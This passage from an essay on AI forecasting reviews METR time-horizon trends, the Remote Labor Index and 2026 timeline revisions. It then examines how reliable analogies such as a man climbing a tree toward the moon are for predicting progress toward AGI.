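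According to METR (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The pace has increased. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling in a little under four months.

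*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January prediction that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours at the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, was at about five hours. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12, and Cotra already thought the prediction was much too conservative.

METR was also running out of tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take more than a year. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the others would take. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

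A new version came out in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

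### Hours are not equal steps either

Time horizons also have a y-axis problem. When a new version of Claude went from five hours to 12, it added seven hours, more than all earlier AI research had. Nobody thinks that one version was a bigger advance than everything before it. Ratios are a more sensible measure, and METR's charts usually show equal ratios as equal steps.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon can differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so part of the early growth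 in horizons was easier than it looked on the chart.

The kind of work also matters. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can mark the results. The people who set the human times were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might be much quicker. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. This is the part of Newman's 2023 description that still applies.

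A forecaster's hardest problem is saying where the road ends. If we start from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed rate, the arrival date depends on which horizon we count as the goal.

| Goal, in human working time | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 2027 | 2028 |
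| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 10.7 | 2029 | 2032 |

On this assumption, making the road ten times longer adds only 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. A speedboat at constant speed would take ten times as long to cross an ocean ten times as wide. The width of the ocean therefore matters little to someone who expects exponential growth, and Newman's analogy is persuasive mainly to people who are unsure that the growth will last. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of training compute and could no longer expand so quickly.

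The table also assumes that some horizon is long enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had used METR's measurements to predict when AI would replace human programmers, but by August they thought the method had "huge weaknesses" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They didn't know which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be. Their forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, had earlier called METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

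### The Remote Labor Index

A second measure with natural units, the Remote Labor Index, counts finished jobs. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. It tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as design, animation and data analysis. The score is the share of projects on which judges consider the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

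The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%, or about six projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. That is very fast progress on work that people wanted done, rather than on puzzles designed for AI. Two other strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21% in Anthropic's table, roughly half the newest model's score.

A straight line through the two records would reach 100% in the middle of 2028. But the line depends on only two points, and the remaining projects may be harder than those agents have already completed. The index also gives no partial credit, so an animation with one bad scene counts the same as an empty file. A model could therefore improve a great deal before its score moved, then pass many projects at once.

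An AI could get a perfect score on the index and still be unable to do much of what people do at work. The index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and these are like the sports that Newman's robot had never tried. It also tests each project separately, whereas an employee has to remember last month's decisions and notice when the instructions are wrong.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested this difference at Epoch AI by giving six models tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but the result fits METR's finding about judgment.

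Wiblin (2026) describes experiments in which other researchers let AI run simulated vending machines, had a group of agents organise live events, and put AI managers in charge of a real café and shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These experiments are much closer to Newman's untried sports, but they are hard to score and harder to compare from year to year. Wiblin counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

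### How the forecasts moved

Expert opinion on how soon AGI will arrive has changed direction several times. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning models in late 2024, many people began to expect AGI very soon. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours reports that forecasts got longer in the second half of 2025, then shorter again early in 2026. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and thought they needed another decade. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) admits to finishing an explanation of why forecasts were getting longer just as they began to get shorter.

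The AI Futures Project also revised its forecasts. In April 2025 it had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) nevertheless brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated programmer forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

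The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

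Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had increased the pace by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

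They then estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgment about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own account | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
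| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The five dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods depend on recent figures from Anthropic, so the dates aren't independent evidence. Outsiders can't check those figures properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. It is also disputed whether AI labour or a late switch to reasoning training caused Anthropic's acceleration.

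METR's report gives evidence about Anthropic's speed, but forecasting a date also requires an estimate of the distance left. At twice the old pace, the nearly 14 months from the forecast to the end of 2027 would bring a little over two years of ordinary progress. The first method in the table assumes no further acceleration and still reaches the goal in that time, so it implies that a superhuman researcher was only about two years of ordinary progress away. Someone who thinks the road is long could accept everything METR found about Anthropic's speed and still reject that estimate.

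Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the forecasts using figures that OpenAI and Google have published on the length of real tasks their models complete for staff. At 80% reliability, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's measurements are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario implied task lengths more than 110 times either company's figure.

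A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work were doubling every four months, they would be only about 20 months behind the extrapolations. That would delay the forecasts but not overturn them. However, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, so the lag is getting longer. Four months is a short period, and the companies may not measure task length as METR does. Still, this is the sceptics' most relevant kind of evidence, because it comes from the messy work that METR's original tasks left out.

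The forecasts differ in what they rest on.

| Source | Made in | Forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Thoughts | 2023 | AGI in decades | The picture of a receding finish line |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | 2024 | AGI by 2026 or 2027, perhaps with a mild delay | A trend, judged by eye |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2026 | AGI in three years (median) | The trend in time horizons |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Several trends and METR's estimate of speed |
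| Naam | November 2026 | Slower progress than the extrapolations imply | Companies' figures on real work |

Trend-based forecasts give dates that can turn out wrong, and forecasters have already had to change several of them. Newman's picture of a receding finish line gives a reason to expect delays, but it doesn't imply "decades". The line could recede for five years or fifty, so the number had to come from his own judgment of how much AI still lacked.

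## Objections to arguing about AI progress by analogy

In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in the Washington Post that people should worry about existing AI rather than superintelligence. Alexander attacked the article in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and several readers replied with analogies.

One reader, Dionysus, imagined a military engineer in Constantinople in the year 1400. The engineer notices that gunpowder weapons keep improving, so he warns that they will one day destroy whole cities and calls for a Gunpowder Safety Committee. He turns out to be roughly right when nuclear weapons are eventually invented. But in 1400 nobody had discovered uranium or knew what an isotope was, so his committee could have done nothing useful. A more sensible colleague tells him to worry about the city walls, which Ottoman cannon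 may soon be able to break.

Another reader, Deiseach, imagined a Stone Age man who piles up rocks and then has a vision of the Burj Khalifa, the 828-metre skyscraper in Dubai. He thinks he just needs more rocks, but no number would be enough, because rock is the wrong material for a slender tower. People had to invent steel and a theory of mechanics first, and piling up rocks teaches almost nothing about either.

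Alexander answered both in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. In his view, the choice of case decides the answer. A historical worry that was foolish makes worrying about AI look foolish, and one that was sensible makes it look sensible. He used Constantinople as an example of both. People who worry about advanced AI are right if today's AI problems are like noisy fireworks and advanced AI is like the Ottoman cannon, but they are wasting their time if today's problems are like the cannon and advanced AI is like the nuclear bomb.

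The cannon helped break the walls in 1453 (53 years after the engineer's speech), and the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945 (545 years after the speech). We would already need a rough idea of how far away advanced AI is to decide which of the two it resembles.

Deiseach's analogy is better in one way, because it includes a reason for the failure. Stone is very strong when squeezed but weak when stretched, and wind bends a slender tower, which stretches one side. However, Deiseach doesn't name a similar weakness in AI. The Burj Khalifa's builders also still used a huge amount of stone even though they needed a new material, because the tower is mostly reinforced concrete, which is largely crushed stone and sand around steel bars.

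The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that "the presentation of an analogical argument is always partisan", because advocates stress similarities and critics stress differences. This undermines attempts to measure an analogy's strength by counting similarities and differences. Mill suggested that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they agree in the next one. If we list two similarities and one difference between AI and the tree, his rule gives a 67% chance that AI will fail as the climber does. If we split the difference into two, the chance falls to 50%, although we have learned nothing.

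### Likeness without a shared cause

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, made a more basic objection in 2008. If two things share a property but not its cause, the resemblance is no reason to expect them to share anything else. The beads of solder on a circuit board look a little like the beads of an abacus, and both devices can add. But the circuit board adds because its designers worked out what its transistors would do, not because its solder looks like beads. The Wright brothers could likewise have explained to someone who had never seen a bird how their wings produced lift.

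By this standard, anyone who compares AI to a tree should be able to explain, without mentioning trees, why progress will stop. Dreyfus tried this in 1965, whereas Brooks admits he chose his analogy to fit what he already believed.

Yudkowsky's argument has held up better than his main example. He mocked researchers who expected neural networks to become intelligent because the brain is also a network. He pointed out that earthworms have neurons too, and that an artificial neuron resembles a real one about as closely as a ball bearing resembles a foot. He thought nobody would succeed in designing AI unless they could explain, without referring to the brain, how the design would produce intelligence. Developers have since built neural networks with very broad abilities, and they still can't explain in much detail how the networks produce them. The resemblance to the brain was weak evidence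 in 2008, but it was a much better hint about which approach to try than he thought.

The economist Robin Hanson, who shared a blog with Yudkowsky at the time, replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that whether a feature is superficial depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hammer and a mask may have similar colours and textures, which is irrelevant to how hard the hammer is to carry but matters if we want to hang them both on a wall.

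By Hanson's test, the tree analogy is suited to showing that a climber can get nearer to a goal and still have no way to reach it, but it leaves out nearly everything a forecast of AI would need, such as what present methods depend on and how quickly researchers find new ones.

### Pictures that people mistake for models

An analogy can also introduce details that nobody has argued for. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) complains that analogies give people the false impression that someone has a specific, credible model of AI. His best example is a comparison Ajeya Cotra repeated in an interview, which likens training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee that may be charming when young but maul you when it grows up. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever, which is usually gentle as an adult.

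One critic replied that the golden retriever is the less typical animal, because people have domesticated very few species. Barnett answered that nobody breeds chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas developers do select AI models for it. Both points are reasonable, and they are more informative than either animal analogy because they concern how AI is made.

Barnett was writing about the dangers of AI, but his complaint also applies to analogies about its progress. Someone who hears about the man in the tree may conclude that AI progress will stop suddenly, that it has covered a negligible part of the distance, and that researchers will have to start over. These are separate claims, and the analogy is not evidence for any of them.

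Analogies are hard to avoid altogether, as Barnett's own forecast shows. He expected AIs to be "born directly into our society", and a reader objected that this makes them sound like children. Barnett replied that he had meant the passage to be evocative, not as an argument.

In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak examines several popular comparisons, including the "stochastic parrot". Emily Bender and colleagues gave language models this name because the models stitch together pieces of text according to probability, without reference to meaning. Barak accepts that training rewards a kind of parroting, but he shows how little this explains. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters had a loss of 1.97, and the full version, with 175 billion, had a loss of 1.73, which means they gave the correct next piece of text a typical probability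 of 14% and 17.7% respectively. The larger model was only slightly better at predicting text, yet it got 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right, compared with 9.2% for the smaller one.

Part of that jump comes from the scoring, which gives no credit for two correct digits out of three. If we treat the digits as independent, accuracy per digit rose from about 45% to 98%. That is still a far bigger change than we would expect from the parrot comparison.

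The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, meaning a compressed copy that has lost some of the detail. He asked how useful a blurry copy could be to people who still have the original. Barak replied that 100 million people were already using it. A better reply now is that language models have produced new proofs, which a compressed copy of the web could not contain.

Barak treats his own favourite comparison the same way. He thinks deep learning resembles human learning more than it resembles statistics. Pupils usually do better when easy lessons come before hard ones, so this comparison suggests that ordering training data by difficulty should be extremely useful, but Barak had yet to see a convincing demonstration that it was. A good analogy can therefore still give a bad prediction, and he found this out only by checking the prediction against experiments.

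He suggests replacing "AI is like X" with "This aspect of AI is like X". In that form, the tree analogy would mean only that test scores, like the climber's height, can keep rising even if the final goal is out of reach, and few people on either side would disagree with that.

### AI booms and winters as a reference class

A sceptic can try to avoid relying on one convenient case by using many. Reference-class forecasting estimates the chance of an event from how often similar events happened in similar situations. Someone planning a tunnel, for example, can look up how late many earlier tunnels were.

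The history of AI seems to suit this approach. Funding and enthusiasm for the field rose in the 1960s and again in the early 1980s, and both times they then fell sharply, in what researchers call an AI winter. The first began around 1974, after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report for the British government, which cut its funding. American agencies were losing patience too. The second began around 1987. Companies were finding that expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to jobs such as configuring computers, were expensive to maintain, and the market for the specialised machines that ran many of them collapsed.

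In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson argues that the AI boom of the time looks much like earlier ones, which he places in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. Each time, people pointed to demonstrations of things machines had never done before, as they later did with AlphaGo. He thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

Three booms are a very short record. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such a record into a probability. If something happened *s* times in *n* attempts, the estimated chance that it will happen next time is

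(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The rule gives very different answers for different reference classes.

| Reference class | Record | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI booms, by Hanson's count, that led to human-level AI | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| Simon's 1957 forecasts that came true within ten years | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| Famous goals that AI eventually reached: the chess title, beating a top Go player, Olympiad gold, the Riemann hypothesis | 4 of 4 | 83% |

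Anyone can tell which class will help their side before doing the calculation. The third is the most blatant choice, because it leaves out every goal AI has not reached. But the first also depends on choices about what to count. Most histories of AI place the second boom in the 1980s and don't count the 1930s, when there were no electronic computers. That leaves two earlier booms and raises the estimate to 25%. Even Hanson's count gives 20%, which is much too high to dismiss.

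We would also see only failures just before a first success. By 1902, every attempt at controlled, powered flight in an aeroplane had failed, but the Wright brothers succeeded the next year. Those failures were a good reason to doubt any particular inventor, but they could not show that flight was a century away.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, lists the many things that people call taking an "outside view", including reference-class forecasting. Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky that people sometimes call plain analogies reference-class forecasting, and that a real reference class needs more cases and a closer match. Under a test Yudkowsky has proposed, a forecaster is using an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another.

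The present boom now differs fairly clearly from earlier ones, none of which produced a single system that could write programs, prove famous theorems and complete paid freelance projects. The difference was much less obvious in 2019, and Hanson was right to ask for evidence that "now is different".

He also had a better argument than the count of booms, which is that most innovation consists of many small improvements. The speed of the best locomotives, for example, rose fairly smoothly over time, and a few famous papers receive only a small share of all citations. If AI progress is similar, and seventy years of work has covered half the distance to AGI, researchers are very unlikely to cover the other half in five years. If AGI instead depends on one unpredictable breakthrough with an average wait of 200 years, the chance of it arriving is 0.5% in any one year and about 2.5% over five years,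 which is unlikely but worth preparing for.

The argument from steady progress depends on knowing how far away AGI is. Hanson relied on experienced researchers to judge this, and said he would be very surprised to meet one who thought AGI was close. Five years later, Dario Amodei was forecasting it for 2026 or 2027. Many other researchers disagreed with Amodei, but Hanson could no longer have cited agreement among experts.

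Hanson himself sometimes uses analogies. *This AI boom will also bust* compares two innovations in pipes, one that makes all pipes cheaper and one that improves only the very largest. If most of the value of pipes lies in many small uses, the second is worth far less, and Hanson thought deep learning was like the second. The analogy explains his view clearly, but only a study of AI could establish whether AI has many small uses.

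The record of AI booms and winters still deserves some weight. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander cites the outside view as one of several reasons to allow that AGI may arrive after 2045. That seems a sensible use of so few cases, because it only widens the range of possible dates.

### Analogies as a source of hypotheses

These objections apply to analogies used as evidence. Analogies have a much better record as a source of ideas to test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several examples. In 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley suggested that electrical force weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does. He knew that a hollow charged sphere has no electrical influence on anything inside it, just as a hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravitational pull on anything inside it. Later experiments confirmed his suggestion.

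In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann was testing a new compound, meperidine, as a treatment for spasms. It made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect researchers had seen only with morphine. He guessed it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it did.

Other analogies misled researchers. In the nineteenth century some physicists thought atoms gave off light as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched the colours of light from hot gases for the patterns that musical notes form. Quantum theory later explained the colours in an entirely different way. Physicists had spent years working from the analogy, but it was specific enough for evidence to count against it.

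Benjamin Franklin set a good example of how to use an analogy. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including colour, a crooked path and the ability to melt metal. Laboratory electricity was also attracted to metal points. Franklin thought lightning probably was too, and he called for a test, writing "Let the experiment be made."

The tree analogy also suggests experiments. Researchers can keep a method fixed, add computing power, and see whether performance stops improving on tasks that nobody trained the model for. If it does, they can try to find out what limited it. In the same experiment, the mountain analogy predicts that performance will keep improving. People who disagree about which analogy fits AI could therefore agree on what to measure.

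Analogies are also useful for teaching. The psychologist Gentner (*Analogy*, 2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations among different things, and says that it can help people quickly apply what they know to an unfamiliar subject. One sentence about a tree can show a newcomer who has never heard of a benchmark why a rising score might not lead to general intelligence. Barnett accepts this use of analogies too.

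### Refuting an argument with a parallel case

A critic can also use the tree to refute a bad argument about AI, even if AI doesn't resemble a tree. *Refutation by Parallel Argument* (2008) examines this method of answering an argument with a parallel one whose flaw is easy to see. Pima Community College's *Analogical Reasoning* explains that if the original argument is supposed to prove its conclusion, the critic needs another argument of the same form with true premises and a false conclusion.

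Here is an argument that people sometimes make about AI:

1. Each advance brings AI nearer to general intelligence.
2. So if the advances continue in the same way, AI will reach general intelligence.

If we replace AI with the man in the tree and general intelligence with the moon, the premise is true and the conclusion is false. The premise therefore doesn't guarantee the conclusion for AI either. Pointing out that AI differs from climbing a tree doesn't answer this objection, because the objection relies only on the form of the argument. Dreyfus's original remark about the tree replied to a definition of progress in the same way.

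Alexander used the same method against Acemoglu. He took Acemoglu to be arguing that AI is already harmful, so people should stop worrying about what it might do later. By the same reasoning, Alexander wrote, climate change already contributes to hurricanes, so nobody needs to worry that it will cause famine by 2100. A reader, Eugene Norman, objected that this was a bad analogy because future climate change is a continuation of what is already happening, whereas narrow AI may never lead to superintelligence.

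Norman was right about the difference, but Alexander was attacking an argument that gave present harm as its only reason, and his reply defeats that argument. However, Acemoglu had also written that nearly all progress in AI so far "has concentrated on narrow tasks". Adding that premise makes Acemoglu's argument stronger, and Alexander's reply doesn't defeat this version because the argument about climate change is no longer parallel.

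*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, gives seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human, all adapted from common arguments against superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* uses the parody to answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that intelligence is hard to define and can't be measured on a single scale. Size has the same problem. It isn't obvious whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, and by some definitions a hot-air balloon has negative weight, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person.

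The joke shows that some comparisons can be clear even when a quality is hard to measure, but not which comparisons between AI and people are clear. Barak, for example, expects a long period in which AI and people are each better at different things. During that period, comparing AI with people would be more like comparing a person with the snake than with the jet.

A single parallel case can defeat a claim of certainty, but it does little damage to a claim of probability. "Most birds can fly, so this bird can probably fly" is still good reasoning even though penguins exist. Similarly, someone who thinks that continued progress will probably lead to AGI can accept that climbing a tree never gets anyone to the moon, and still ask how often progress falls short in this way.

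It can also be unclear which arguments are parallel. Every argument has the form "this is true, so that is true", including countless bad ones, so a critic who described the form that loosely could refute anything. The philosopher Trudy Govier, who calls the method refutation by logical analogy, says that it depends on seeing which features of an argument are significant. She finds a "puzzling indeterminacy" in the notion of form. The person whose argument is under attack can also reply by adding a premise. A defender of AI progress might say that the same methods keep working on new kinds of task, which has no counterpart in the tree analogy. That reply improves the argument, and the analogy is then useful because it led the defender to state the premise.

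Refuting an argument also doesn't show that its conclusion is false. The analogy of climbing a tree to reach the moon shows that getting nearer to a goal doesn't guarantee reaching it, but AI could still reach general intelligence next year. To predict that AI will stall, a sceptic has to show that AI progress resembles the climb in whatever way makes the climber fail. People often move from the refutation to the prediction without noticing, because the same analogy can express both.

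### Two conditions for a good analogy

Prediction therefore needs a stricter standard. According to common advice listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, an analogy is stronger if the two cases have more similarities, and weaker if they have more differences or if we know little about them. A modest conclusion is also easier to support than a bold one. These rules can conflict. The philosopher Susan Stebbing thought Reid's argument for life on other planets was reasonable because its conclusion was so modest, while Mill rejected it because people knew so little about the planets.

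Counting similarities also fails when the similarities are irrelevant. "Has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules for swans as "has the same length as" does for lines. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect lines of the same length to do so.

Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, proposes two conditions instead:

- **Prior association:** in the source, there is a clear connection between the features that the two cases share and the further feature that we want to infer.
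- **Potential for generalisation:** there is reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, and we know of no critical difference that would break it.

His example comes from geometry. Among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, we might guess that among boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume.

To check the first condition, we ask why a square has the largest area of any rectangle with the same perimeter. If the sides are *a* and *b*, fixing the perimeter fixes *a* + *b*, and the area is *ab*. Two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal.

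To check the second condition, we ask whether this reason also works for boxes. A box with edges *a*, *b* and *c* has faces with areas *ab*, *bc* and *ca*, so fixing the surface area fixes their sum. Their product is (*abc*)², the square of the volume. Three positive numbers with a fixed sum also have the largest product when they are equal, so the best box has equal faces and is a cube. The analogy is good because the same reason applies in both cases, and the box's extra corners don't affect it.

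### Testing the tree and the mountain

The tree analogy compares AI to a climber because effort takes both higher and each gain brings them nearer to their goal. The argument is that AI, like the climber, will therefore never reach its goal. We can test this argument in four steps.

1. **Find the reason for the failure.** The man fails because the tree ends and he can't climb through empty space. Neither of the shared features explains this, since the woman on the mountain has both and succeeds. The analogy therefore fails the first condition as it stands.
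2. **Put the real reason in their place.** The man's method depends on branches, and these run out long before the moon. With this as the shared feature, the connection in the source is perfectly clear.
3. **Check whether AI has that feature.** Present methods depend on human writing and on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Both are limited, but nobody has shown that either will run out before AI reaches general intelligence.
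4. **Look for a critical difference.** The height of the tree is fixed during the climb, and that is essential to the man's failure. AI researchers change their methods as they go, as OpenAI did when it added reinforcement learning to language models. This difference is very damaging to a prediction about AI research as a whole. It does no harm to a prediction about one method that nobody changes.

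If someone completed the third step by proving that present methods need something that will run out too soon, the tree analogy would be unnecessary. Any method stops working when it runs out of something it needs, so the conclusion about AI would follow from that rule alone. Aristotle thought that some arguments from an example rely on a general rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia similarly points out that we no longer need the example once we know the rule.

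The comparison with the man in the tree works for Deep Blue because it meets both conditions. Deep Blue's skill came entirely from chess knowledge, so it had no way to progress beyond chess. But we know this from studying how IBM built the machine. Someone who knew only that it kept winning could not have learned this from the analogy.

The mountain analogy meets the first condition a little better, because climbing helps explain why the woman reaches the summit but not why the man fails to reach the moon. But climbing gets her there only because unbroken ground leads from where she stands to the top. The counterpart in AI would be a series of improvements, each within reach of the last, that leads to general intelligence. The models since GPT-3 have followed such a series so far, but nobody has seen the rest of it, so this version of the argument also has an unproven premise at the third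 step.

Climbing a mountain also differs critically from AI progress, because a climber's whole body goes up together, whereas an AI system can improve enormously at one ability and not at all at another. General intelligence requires both abilities. GPT-5, for example, scored more than halfway up Hendrycks and colleagues' scale without any progress on long-term memory storage.
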